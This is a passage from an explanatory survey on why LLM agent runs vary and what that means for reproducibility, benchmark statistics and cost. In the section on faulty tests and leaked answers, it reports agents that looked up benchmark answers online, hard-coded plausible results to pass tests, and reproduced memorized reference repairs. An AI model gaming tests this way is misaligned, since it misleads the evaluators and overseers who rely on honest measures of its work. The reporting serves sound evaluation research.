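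Mixture-of-experts models have another source of variation because they send each token through only some parts of the network. *DiFR* (2025) explains that other users' tokens in the batch can affect which parts process a given token.

Bellibatlu and colleagues found that traffic on their own server could change the model's output. When the server handled one request at a time at temperature 0, each test prompt produced the same text in all 20 attempts. When other requests were running, four of 12 test conditions produced more than one text.

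### One changed token

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and the responses diverged further after that.

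Each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so once two runs differ in one token, the model is continuing different texts. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) compared answers that Llama-3.1-8B generated with and without other traffic on the server. The answers typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but most differed again almost immediately after it.

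Agent runs are long, so small differences have more chances to matter. Suppose rounding changes one token in 10,000. A 500-token answer would then stay the same 95% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰), but a 20,000-token agent run would stay the same only 14% of the time. A changed token can also change an action, and then the environment returns a different observation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, two runs at temperature 0 on the same software repair matched for 93 tokens and then took different approaches.

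### Batch-invariant computation and its cost

Thinking Machines Lab solves this by fixing the order of addition for every batch size. In the example above, the software would always compute (a + b) + (c + d), whether or not other requests were present. With this batch-invariant computation, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

The fixed order is slower because it can't adapt to the amount of work. In a test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement. SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, added a similar mode the same month. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that requests took 34% longer on average with the mode's two faster versions, and recommends the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

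The slowdown also affects people who don't need repeatable answers. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handled 11 requests at once at 931 tokens per second. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use the slower method, and the speed fell to 415. Their alternative generates tokens the fast way, then recomputes them in groups of a fixed size. If a token doesn't match, the software discards everything from there on and continues from the last matching token. More than half of requests needed no correction, and requests that don't need repeatability skip the check.

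Zhao and colleagues instead keep the batch size constant by adding blank entries, and process each new prompt separately. For one batch of 32 requests, generating the next token for each took 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary software, 88.4 with batch-invariant computation and 32.6 with their method. The slowdown from making results repeatable has therefore shrunk considerably since 2025, but repeatable generation is still slower than ordinary generation.

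These guarantees hold only for the same hardware and software. Different types of graphics processor add numbers in different orders, even at the same batch size. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents replacements for a model's most computation-heavy layers that produced bit-identical results on three generations of Nvidia processors. They were 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as an earlier method from Yuan and colleagues, which stores the weights in BF16 but calculates in FP32. That method makes differences between processors rare but doesn't rule them out.

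### Changes in the environment

Exact arithmetic helps only if the agent receives the same input. Shops change their prices, search engines reorder their results, and a provider may update the model behind an unchanged name. Cooper and colleagues noticed that the standard prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date. When a test ran past midnight, the changed date caused up to 37.6% of prompts to produce different outputs on processors that would otherwise have agreed.

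*CONTRACTBENCH* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) removed this kind of change by using a simulated clock and a seed that fixes every random element of the environment. The models ran at temperature 0. Its 33 tasks involve links, passwords and other data that expire or that the agent must copy exactly. In one task, an agent has to download three files through links that expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. The agent gets all three files if it starts with the shortest-lived link, but if it leaves that link until last, the link will have expired.

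Repeated runs gave the same result in 86.6% of 733 combinations of model and task. That figure may make the agents look steadier than they are, because a model that fails the same task every time also counts as consistent, and several models failed nearly every task. Most of the variation came from eight tasks, most of which depend on timing or a long chain of steps.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining variation to the agents' changing strategies under time pressure. But at temperature 0 a model doesn't choose its strategy at random, so something else must have changed the first token that differed. The most likely cause is rounding on the servers that ran the models, which the experiment didn't control. Under tight deadlines, a small difference in the text would then be enough to make one run succeed and another fail.

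### The same tools with different arguments

Two runs can differ in wording and still do the same thing. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, May 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent calls from the arguments it gives them, such as a date or a search phrase. Six models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, attempted 19 office tasks ten times each at a temperature of 1. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models and the servers running them.

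To compare the tools used in two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one run's list of calls into the other's, divided that count by the length of the longer list, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches the email, looks up a contact and creates an event, and another skips the contact lookup, their similarity is 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67. To compare arguments, Yagubyan divided the number of matching values by the number of distinct values across the two calls. Two calls that agree on the date and time of a meeting but not on its title share two of four distinct values, so their similarity is 0.5.

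On average, tool similarity was 0.87 and argument similarity 0.69. The final written answers were identical in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Vague requests, such as "What should I focus on this week?", reduced argument similarity to 0.52, compared with 0.72 for clearer ones. Vagueness had a larger effect than the choice of model, so clarifying a request may improve consistency more than changing the model.

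Only tool consistency was associated with success. Agents completed 90.2% of runs correctly when tool similarity was at least 0.90, compared with 61.2% when it was lower. Argument similarity had no significant relationship with success.

This result is partly built into the scoring, because a run that skipped any required tool failed automatically, while the checks on arguments accepted many variants. Yagubyan also found that when runs differed, 60% of the time they first did so in the first two calls, and suggests monitoring only those calls. But even the hard tasks took only about three calls on average, so there were few later calls in which runs could differ.

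When an agent places medical orders, a change in one argument can change a patient's dose. At a temperature of 0.7, Llama-3.1-8B placed orders in 43 of Bellibatlu and colleagues' 50 tasks. In 28 of the 43, the content of the orders varied between runs, including test codes, recorded values, medications and doses. In 26, the agent placed an order in some runs but not in others. In 22, the benchmark recorded five failures per task without showing that the agent had failed in different ways. The study tested small, compressed models, so the rates may not apply to stronger ones, but it shows why an operator should compare the orders as well as the scores.

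### A harness with one permitted path

If an agent's steps vary, a harness can prescribe them. *Harness Engineering for Predictable Agentic Systems* (Dhage, 2026) tested this in August 2026 with two tasks, calculating expected losses on 12 loans and classifying 10 contract clauses. Each task has four stages: load the data, check it, do the calculation or classification, and write a report.

The first harness allowed only this order of stages and one tool per stage. It checked every tool's output and retried a failed stage a limited number of times. The second harness also required the agent, before using any tool, to submit a plan as a structured list pairing each stage with its tool. If the plan didn't match the permitted sequence, the harness prompted the agent again, up to twice by default, and then stopped the run.

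Dhage ran every combination 100 times and measured the share of runs whose complete record, including the plan, exactly matched the most common record.

| Task | Model | No harness | First harness | With plan check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 93% | 98% |
| Contract clauses | Qwen2.5-7B | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| Loan losses | Gemma 3 27B | 42% | 55% | 100% |
| Contract clauses | Gemma 3 27B | 56% | 38% | 100% |

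The first harness improved reproducibility in one of the four cases and reduced it in both contract cases. In the remaining case, Qwen on loans, reproducibility rose slightly, but the change wasn't statistically significant. With the plan check, every case except Qwen on loans became fully reproducible. Qwen failed to call a tool in two of its 100 loan runs, although Dhage says in the abstract that all four cases became fully reproducible.

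The first harness's odd results came from the wording of the plans. The tools, their order and the final outputs matched in nearly all successful runs, with or without a harness. But the agent also wrote a plan in its own words, and a record with "load_document" didn't match one with "Load Document". With the plan check, the harness recorded the approved list of stages and tools instead of the model's text, which removed this difference.

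So the jump to 100% came more from a change in what the harness recorded than from a change in what the agents did. Success had been between 97% and 100% from the start. The experiment still shows that a difference in capitalization alone can change a strict measure of reproducibility. It doesn't show whether a plan check would make an agent with real choices more consistent, because each task had only one permitted path. A conventional program could follow that path and call the model only to interpret text.

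The agent used 15% to 17% fewer tokens with the full harness than with no harness. Qwen also finished 14% to 25% sooner, but Gemma took 41% to 47% longer, perhaps because it needed more attempts to write a valid plan, though Dhage didn't count the attempts.

### Is variation a defect?

Thinking Machines Lab treats this variation as a bug to be fixed. A developer who changes a harness and gets a different result needs to know whether the change caused it. A bank or hospital may have to replay a decision for an auditor. Reinforcement learning can also suffer, because the software that generates attempts and the software that updates the model may compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. In one of the company's experiments, the reward collapsed partway through training. Either making the two computations identical or applying a standard statistical correction was enough to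 prevent the collapse.

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Stochastic CHAOS*. A language model defines a range of possible answers, and they argue that reducing this range to a single answer hides both what the model can do and how it can fail. Sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote often beats relying on one answer. If an agent repeats itself exactly, five attempts succeed no more often than one, so pass@5 equals pass@1. Exact repetition also hides rare failures. A dangerous action that occurs in 1% of sampled runs will probably not appear in a single test, but 300 varied runs have a 95% chance of revealing it.

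These are good arguments for sampling, and sampling still works with batch-invariant computation. SGLang's version lets the user set a seed for each request at any temperature. An operator can therefore make five different attempts with five seeds and later replay any of them exactly, provided the tools also return the same results. Rounding differences add little variety, judging by the 992 identical birthplaces.

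*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning made a game-playing model's moves less varied. Raising the temperature widened the original model's choices but couldn't restore meaningful variety after fine-tuning. A team that fine-tunes an agent for reliability may therefore get less from repeated attempts.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, propose letting the agent's steps vary and checking the result before it takes effect. The team decides beforehand which properties of the result matter and what requirements it must meet. For a software change, the properties might be the behaviour under test, the affected interfaces and any new dependencies. Two patches with the same properties count as equivalent even if their code differs, and only a result that passes the check enters the official version.

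Checking results suits most agent work better than demanding identical runs, because it allows several attempts and still gives an auditor a record of why the team accepted a result. It depends on a good check, which is often hard to create. The check also has to come before any step that nobody can undo, since discarding a bad patch doesn't take back an email the agent sent while working on it.

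## Can published results about agents be reproduced?

A team can work with an inconsistent agent by checking each result before it takes effect, but those checks don't help a reader judge a report that a new harness raised success from 40% to 42%. Either figure could have been different on another run, so the reader needs to know how much the score varies across runs of the same setup and whether anyone else could repeat the experiment.

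### Ten runs instead of one

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, February 2026) measured this variation on the 500 software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The study tested three open-weight models: Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for programming) and the much larger Devstral-2. Each model ran with two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at its recommended temperature and at temperature 0. Ten runs of each of the 12 combinations produced 60,000 trajectories. The table gives the average success rate and the standard deviation between runs.

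| Model | Temperature | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.6 | 16.4% ± 0.7 | 23.9% ± 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0 | 16.4% ± 1.2 | 22.3% ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 1.0 | 31.4% ± 1.0 | 34.4% ± 1.5 |
| DeepSWE-preview | 0 | 20.4% ± 1.0 | 19.2% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0.2 | 63.5% ± 1.1 | 34.9% ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2 | 0 | 63.8% ± 1.6 | 35.4% ± 1.7 |

The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination of model and harness. Setting the temperature to 0 never made the scores steadier, and it lowered DeepSWE's score by 11 points with one harness and 15 with the other. Devstral-2 scored almost 29 points higher with nano-agent than with the other harness, a far larger difference than the variation between identical runs. A paper that reports a score without describing the harness omits most of what a reader needs to know.

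With R2E-Gym at temperature 1, DeepSWE had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, its pass^5 would have been 0.5%, so DeepSWE, like GPT-4o in τ-bench, was reliable on some tasks and erratic on others. Devstral-2 with nano-agent was steadier, with a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

Runs diverged early, often within the first few percent of their tokens. For DeepSWE with nano-agent, the median first difference came at token 5 when the temperature was 1 and at token 56 when it was 0. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to vary more, but they didn't test this.

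### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents each have a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, the median in these experiments. The difference between one run of each has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.1 points. Two runs of the same agent will differ by 3 points or more about 16% of the time. If one agent is 2 points better on average, it will still get the lower score about 17% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each agent reduces the standard error to 1.5 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.67 points, and the better agent then almost always scores higher.

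A power analysis turns this around and calculates how many runs would reveal an improvement of a given size. To detect a difference Δ when the standard deviation is σ, each agent needs

n ≥ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ²/Δ²

runs. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding a real one. With σ = 1.5, an improvement of 2 points takes nine runs per agent and an improvement of 1 point takes 36. Two runs are enough for 5 points. The large gains in the literature are therefore fairly safe from this kind of noise, while a gain of 2 points from a single run says very little.

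### The tasks are a sample too

More runs reduce only one kind of error. The tasks in a benchmark are a sample of all the tasks people might give an agent, and a different sample would produce a different score even if the agent never varied. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, separate the two errors. With n tasks and T attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

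σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT),

where σ_b² is the variance between tasks, which differ in difficulty, and σ_w² is the variance between attempts at the same task. Extra attempts shrink only the second term, so a team with a fixed budget should add tasks before it adds attempts. If σ_b² is five times σ_w², 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% smaller than 10 tasks with 40 attempts each.

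DeepSWE's results with R2E-Gym at temperature 1 allow a rough estimate of σ_w² and σ_b². At a success rate of 34.4%, the total variance of a single attempt is 0.344 × 0.656 ≈ 0.226. A standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs of 500 tasks implies that σ_w² is about 500 × 0.015² ≈ 0.113, which leaves about 0.113 for σ_b². The choice of tasks therefore adds an error of about 1.5 points, as much as the randomness of a single run. Averaging ten runs reduces the total error from 2.1 points to 1.6, but further runs could not bring it below 1.5.

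When two agents attempt the same tasks, much of the task error cancels because a hard sample lowers both scores. Ten runs of each agent can therefore be enough to tell which is better on these 500 repairs, but they leave more doubt about which is better at repairing software in general.

An agent's average score can also stay steady across runs while its individual results change. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on the same programming scenarios, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a scale of 100. Yet on 16 of the 32 test points, the agent passed formal verification in some runs and failed it in others.

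Mustahsan and colleagues propose reporting the intraclass correlation, a measure from psychology and medicine, next to accuracy:

ICC = σ_b²/(σ_b² + σ_w²).

The ICC is 1 if every task always has the same outcome and 0 if all tasks have the same chance of success. For DeepSWE in the example above, it is about 0.5. Two agents can both have 73% accuracy but ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. The first fails mostly on the same tasks, so its developers know where to look for the cause, while the second fails on different tasks from run to run.

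The researchers tested the measure by having models answer questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and tools, 64 times each. At the hardest level, GPT-4o with web search had 6.6% accuracy and an ICC of 0.304, while GPT-5 had 44.2% and 0.629. They conclude that GPT-5 is more consistent as well as more capable. But the ICC is a ratio, and the total variance rose too. These figures imply a σ_w² of about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results on a given question varied more than those of GPT-4o, which varied little because it nearly always failed.

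Mustahsan and colleagues also say that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the ICC rises with it. That seems too strict, since an agent that used to fail some tasks every time and now solves them half the time has improved, even if the ICC has not risen. They sensibly recommend reporting σ_w² as well. Estimates of the ICC settled after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks, but took at least 32 on complex reasoning.

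### Repeating the training

Repeating the training produces a different model, so a claim about a training method also depends on how much results vary between runs. Raoof and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent with 8 billion parameters three times, from the same starting model and on the same tasks. The runs were only near-replicates, because the models were saved after different numbers of training steps and one run used a different learning rate. Average scores ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the main benchmarks and from 26.5% to 28.5% on benchmarks outside the development set.

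The team also tested one of the three models twice. Its two scores differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most benchmarks, and by about 11 points on a finance benchmark with 50 tasks. Across the three training runs, scores varied by 1.5 points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, and by 2.7 to 5.3 points on benchmarks with 50 to 127 tasks. Raoof and colleagues conclude that most of the variation on a single benchmark comes from evaluation noise rather than differences between the trained models.

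Three runs are too few to measure training noise precisely, but they help in interpreting the team's other results. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points on the main benchmarks, well beyond the spread between runs. In a comparison of eight sources of training tasks, the best source led to an average score of 21.7% and the second best to 17.4%, so the best source's lead is probably real. The other six scored between 14.1% and 16.2%, too close to rank. Training noise can be much larger, as it was when Dilkes and colleagues trained eight agents on Snake.

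Automatic harness design has the same two sources of noise. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods that improve the prompts, stored skills or code around a fixed model. They ran each method at least eight times per model and benchmark, and tested every resulting harness 8 or 16 times. They also collected 171 results from nine papers on such methods, with a median lead of 3.4 points over the strongest competitor. None of these results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged more than one run of the method.

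Detecting a 3.4-point lead would take about five runs per method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. If researchers run four methods once each on Terminal-Bench and pick the highest score, they find the best method 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

Noise also weakens the methods themselves, because they keep whichever change scores higher. Zeng and colleagues generated 100 candidate skills and confirmed that some helped. But when they compared two candidates by their scores, they picked the better one only about half the time. This could explain why harness search has worked in some experiments and failed in others.

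Some reported gains are 10 to 40 points, far too large to be noise. For gains above 3 points, Zeng and colleagues found that adding one sentence to the original prompt reproduced a median of 90% of the improvement. The sentence usually exploited a quirk of the evaluation, such as a grader that accepted only one answer format. After they repaired the evaluations that allowed such shortcuts, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. Repeated runs would not have exposed this problem, because the gain appears every time.

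### Faulty tests and leaked answers

Faulty grading affects even widely used benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82 of the 500 in the full benchmark. The most common fault was a test that only one particular implementation could pass. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name missing from the task description, so a correct repair that uses another name fails.

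Models had also been trained on some of the answers. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 reproduced the exact reference repair for one task, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced another from little more than the task's identifier. Faulty tests make this problem worse, because a model that has memorized the expected function name can pass a test that a better programmer would fail.

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were also broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder reported that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Claude Opus 5 scored 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro. If every broken task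 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be about 70%, so models evidently pass some of them, perhaps by guessing or remembering what the tests expect.

These faults matter for the study of overconfidence by Kaddour and colleagues, who drew their 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. When a bad test rejects a correct patch, an agent that was rightly confident looks overconfident. In the worst case, with 30 correct patches wrongly rejected, GPT-5.2-Codex would have succeeded on 65% of the tasks instead of 35%. Its average prediction after an ordinary review was 73%. All three models would still have been overconfident in their ordinary reviews, but GPT and Claude only slightly. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports a similar effect in τ-bench, where nearly all agents predicted their own success better once researchers removed tasks with known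 grading errors.

Other problems show up only when someone reads the logs. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built a common system for testing agents and used it to run 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. They published all the logs and used a language model to search some of them for suspicious behaviour. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, an agent had found the benchmark's answers online. On two other benchmarks, agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. The team also discovered, after paying for the τ-bench evaluation, that one harness in the benchmark's official repository contained real test tasks among its examples.

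### Models and harnesses that change

A researcher who wants to repeat an experiment also needs the same model and harness. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping its name. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers, could by default serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. When OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, several harnesses stopped working. If a provider withdraws a model altogether, nobody outside the company can repeat the experiment.

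Comparisons between models are fragile for a similar reason. Before this project, only two of the nine benchmarks had results for four or more of the chosen models with the same harness. On a set of web tasks, Claude models did better with a harness called Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct, so the choice of harness could determine which company's models scored higher. If a company doesn't publish its harness, outsiders can't tell how much of a score is due to the model.

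Even a published harness can have faults that look like model errors. On three of the benchmarks, agents ran into a problem such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed.

### Has practice changed?

Some researchers and leaderboards now repeat their runs. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard uses five attempts at each of its 89 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) follows the recommendations of Bjarnason and colleagues and uses 52 runs per combination, but on only one task.

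*Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) offers a compromise for teams with less money. Running all 32 combinations three times would have cost about $7,500, so the researchers repeated only the eight baselines and nine other combinations. They used these repeated runs to estimate the noise, then judged the 15 combinations they had run once against that estimate. This assumes that the single runs are about as noisy as the repeated ones, which the researchers partly checked.

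In May, *SaaS-Bench* (2026) still described single-run evaluation as common practice, and warned that two models with the same best score, 0.80, differed greatly in how often they could repeat it. The results for Kimi K2.7 Code, which are among the strongest evidence for reinforcement learning, also come from one run per benchmark.

Official guidance is still developing. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) consulted on a draft guide to benchmark evaluations until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* states that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge". The Princeton researchers objected that the draft treats the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated runs to be a basic requirement and use five per task themselves.

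A separate NIST publication shows how a statistical model can measure uncertainty more precisely, but its examples are sets of questions rather than agent tasks. In July 2026, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that excludes agent evaluations and refers readers to other sources, including the NIST guide. NIST has also started testing models on data they can't have seen, which directly addresses the problem of leaked answers. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that this testing is beginning with vision-language models.

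### What open weights solve

With open weights, researchers can keep an exact copy of a model and run it again years later, even if its developer has changed or withdrawn it. They can also choose and report the numerical format and serving software.

Running a model on one's own processors at temperature 0 doesn't make its scores repeatable. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this with Qwen3-32B, its success rate with R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. Batch-invariant computation could remove the numerical differences, but not changes in the environment. A study may also depend on a closed model for grading, as the GAIA experiments did with OpenAI's o4-mini.

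Open weights also don't show what data a model was trained on. Outsiders can download DeepSeek V4, for instance, but can't search its training data for benchmark tasks. Raoof and colleagues released their training data, code and models, so other groups can check the data for leaked answers and repeat both the training and the tests. Their main reinforcement learning run took about 46 hours on 24 graphics processors.

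## What agents cost to run and to train

A team pays for a training run like that once, but it pays for the agent's decisions for as long as the agent is in use. Efficiency has two parts: the experience an agent needs to learn a task, and the computation it needs for each decision. Reinforcement learning from scratch takes a lot of experience, but the small network it produces can choose actions with very little computation. A pretrained model can often attempt a new task without any practice, but every token it writes requires a pass through a very large network.

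### Searching 25 squares

An older experiment, from *Foundation Models as World Models* (Sasso, Conserva and colleagues, 2025), shows how much practice a pretrained model can save. The agent starts in one corner of a grid of 25 squares and has 50 steps to reach a reward. In the easy version, the reward is always in the opposite corner and the prompt gives its position. GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 reached it in 95% to 100% of episodes without practice, while two small Gemma models never reached it. Reinforcement learning agents needed several hundred steps of practice to learn the task.

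In the hard version, the reward is on a random square and the agent has to search for it. Visiting every square takes only 24 moves, so a perfect agent would always succeed. GPT-4 found the reward in 84% of episodes with its best prompt and Gemini 1.5 in 86%. They missed it in the rest because they tended to get stuck in one part of the grid. Reinforcement learning agents learned to search the whole grid, but training them took a million steps.

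Sasso and colleagues also used the models as simulators that predict the next square and the reward after each move. When given the rules explicitly, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 predicted all 100 combinations of square and move correctly, while the smaller Gemma model got 12% right. A reinforcement learning agent that practised only in GPT-4's simulation learned the best route in the easy grid before taking any real steps. In the hard grid, this practice greatly reduced the real experience the agent needed, even though GPT-4 spread its "random" rewards unevenly.

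A million simulated steps would be very expensive if each one needed a call to GPT-4. The researchers stored the model's predictions and reused them, which works because such a small grid has few possible situations. A few lines of ordinary code could also simulate this grid perfectly. A language model is worth using as a simulator only where real practice is expensive and simulation code is hard to write.

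### Calling the model only at first

An agent can also rely on a language model while it has little experience, then switch to a method that needs less computation. *Efficient Sequential Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and Zhu, 2024) combines a language model with a bandit algorithm, a light statistical program that learns from rewards. In each round, the agent receives a text, picks a label and learns whether the label was right.

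The software randomly chooses whether the model or the algorithm picks the label, and the algorithm learns from the result either way. The chance of calling the model starts high and falls over time. In the simplest version, it is C/t^α at round t, within fixed limits, where C and α are constants that the developer chooses. The developer can add up these probabilities to get the expected number of calls in advance. A more elaborate version adjusts the chance according to whether the model or the algorithm has been doing better.

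With the more elaborate version, the combination of the model and the algorithm chose a correct tag from 13,330 possibilities for 33.6% of 1.19 million Amazon products. Neither reached 5.5% alone. The combination called the model in only 1.5% of rounds.

On a second task, with 311 possible labels, the smallest model took 52 times as long as the algorithm to make a choice. The combination called that model in 6.2% of rounds, so its average choice took about four times as long as the algorithm's (0.062 × 52 + 0.938 ≈ 4.2). The combination was right 17.1% of the time, compared with 11.8% for the algorithm alone and 12.4% for a language model ten times larger. The model's early choices gave the algorithm better examples to learn from. But an algorithm trained only on the model's choices was right 6.7% of the time, so it also needed its own exploration.

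These models were small, with at most 780 million parameters, and no choice affected which text came next. But the idea of using the model early and then running without it has lasted, and AutoHarness's code-only policy takes it furthest.

### The growing transcript

Most agents call the model at every step, and the harness sends the whole history each time. Suppose the first prompt has L tokens and each step adds d. The prompt at step t then has L + (t − 1)d tokens, so over T steps the model reads

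Σₜ [L + (t − 1)d] = TL + dT(T − 1)/2

tokens. With L = 2,000 and d = 500, 100 steps read about 2.7 million tokens and 200 steps about 10.4 million. The last of the 100 prompts is only 51,500 tokens long, so the model reads about 52 times as much text as the transcript contains. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the reading, because the second term grows with the square of T.

Real agents show the same pattern. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on the 500 repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using a harness that keeps the full history. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as an ordinary conversation about code, and most of the cost came from input. If each step adds about the same amount, total input grows quadratically, not exponentially as the paper says.

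### Caching and summaries

Two common methods reduce this cost. In prompt caching, the provider stores its intermediate results for a prompt, reuses them when the next prompt begins with exactly the same text, and charges much less for the repeated part. In summarization, the harness replaces older history with a short summary, so the prompt stops growing.

The table compares them for the same agent. It assumes that a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, and that the harness condenses the history into 1,000 tokens after every 20 steps. The figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of the model's output and any fee for storing the cache.

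| Steps | Full history | Full history with caching | Summaries without caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 million | 0.31 million | 0.81 million |
| 200 | 10.4 million | 1.13 million | 1.65 million |
| 400 | 40.7 million | 4.25 million | 3.33 million |

*Input cost, expressed as the number of tokens at full price*

Caching makes every run much cheaper, but the cost still grows almost with the square of the number of steps. With summaries, the cost grows in proportion to the number of steps, so they are cheaper than caching in the longest run. A harness can use both, but each new summary changes the text, so the provider has to process everything after that point again. A summary can also drop something the agent needs. When Gumaan's harness deleted failed calls from the history, a small agent repeated them far more often.

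*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saves when agents answer research questions with a search tool and 10,000 tokens of instructions. Caching cut costs by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and 78% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by less than half for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Caching only the instructions saved about as much as caching everything, because the instructions were large compared with the rest of the prompt. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about very long transcripts. The savings also exclude the cost of first filling the cache, which the team did before measuring.

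A small mistake in the harness can eliminate the savings from prompt caching. If the instructions begin with the current time, no two prompts start with the same text and the provider can't reuse earlier computation. Moving the time to the end of the instructions fixes the problem.

### Expensive runs are not better runs

Even with caching, rereading can be the largest expense. Bai and colleagues found that cached input was the largest cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every phase of the work, from setup to the final checks.

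They also ran each model four times on every task. The most expensive run typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another. The success rate rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly viewed and edited the same files.

Some models also use far more tokens than others on tasks they can't solve. Kimi K2 used about 2 million more tokens on the 100 tasks that every model failed than on the 230 that every model solved. For GPT-5, the difference was under half a million. This is one result of poor self-evaluation, since an agent that doesn't detect that it is failing keeps going.

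Asking an agent to estimate its token use beforehand doesn't help much. The correlation between predicted and actual use was at most 0.39, and all the models underestimated. Rewording the task description doesn't make token use more consistent either. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), token use varied by a factor of 1.34 between reruns of an identical description, and none of the other descriptions tested changed that spread. The same study found that the distribution of costs is easy to predict, so a company can budget for a thousand tasks more easily than for one. For a single task, a hard token limit is safer than a forecast.

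### Too slow for fast control

Latency, the delay between an observation and the action that follows, is harder to reduce than monetary cost. In the *CoRun* experiments on repeatable output, ordinary software took 19.4 milliseconds to generate one token for each of 32 requests. At that speed, a ten-token command takes about 0.2 seconds, and 500 tokens of reasoning take almost ten seconds. The gameplay recordings behind *Game-TARS* capture an action every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so a human player would make two to four moves while the model wrote a ten-token command.

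Caching shortens only the time the model needs to read the prompt. Lumer and colleagues found that the first token arrived 6% to 31% sooner with the best caching setting for each model. Caching everything made GPT-4o's first token arrive about 9% later, probably because storing search results took time and brought no benefit. Even with the best settings, a large model remains far slower than a game controller or a robot's motors.

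A large model can still help with fast tasks if it doesn't have to choose each action in real time. It can write a controller, as GPT-6.1 Sol did for its spaceship. It can also train a faster network or set goals for it. In office work and programming, a delay of a few seconds rarely matters, so the main reason to prefer a small model is price.

### Small models with adapted harnesses

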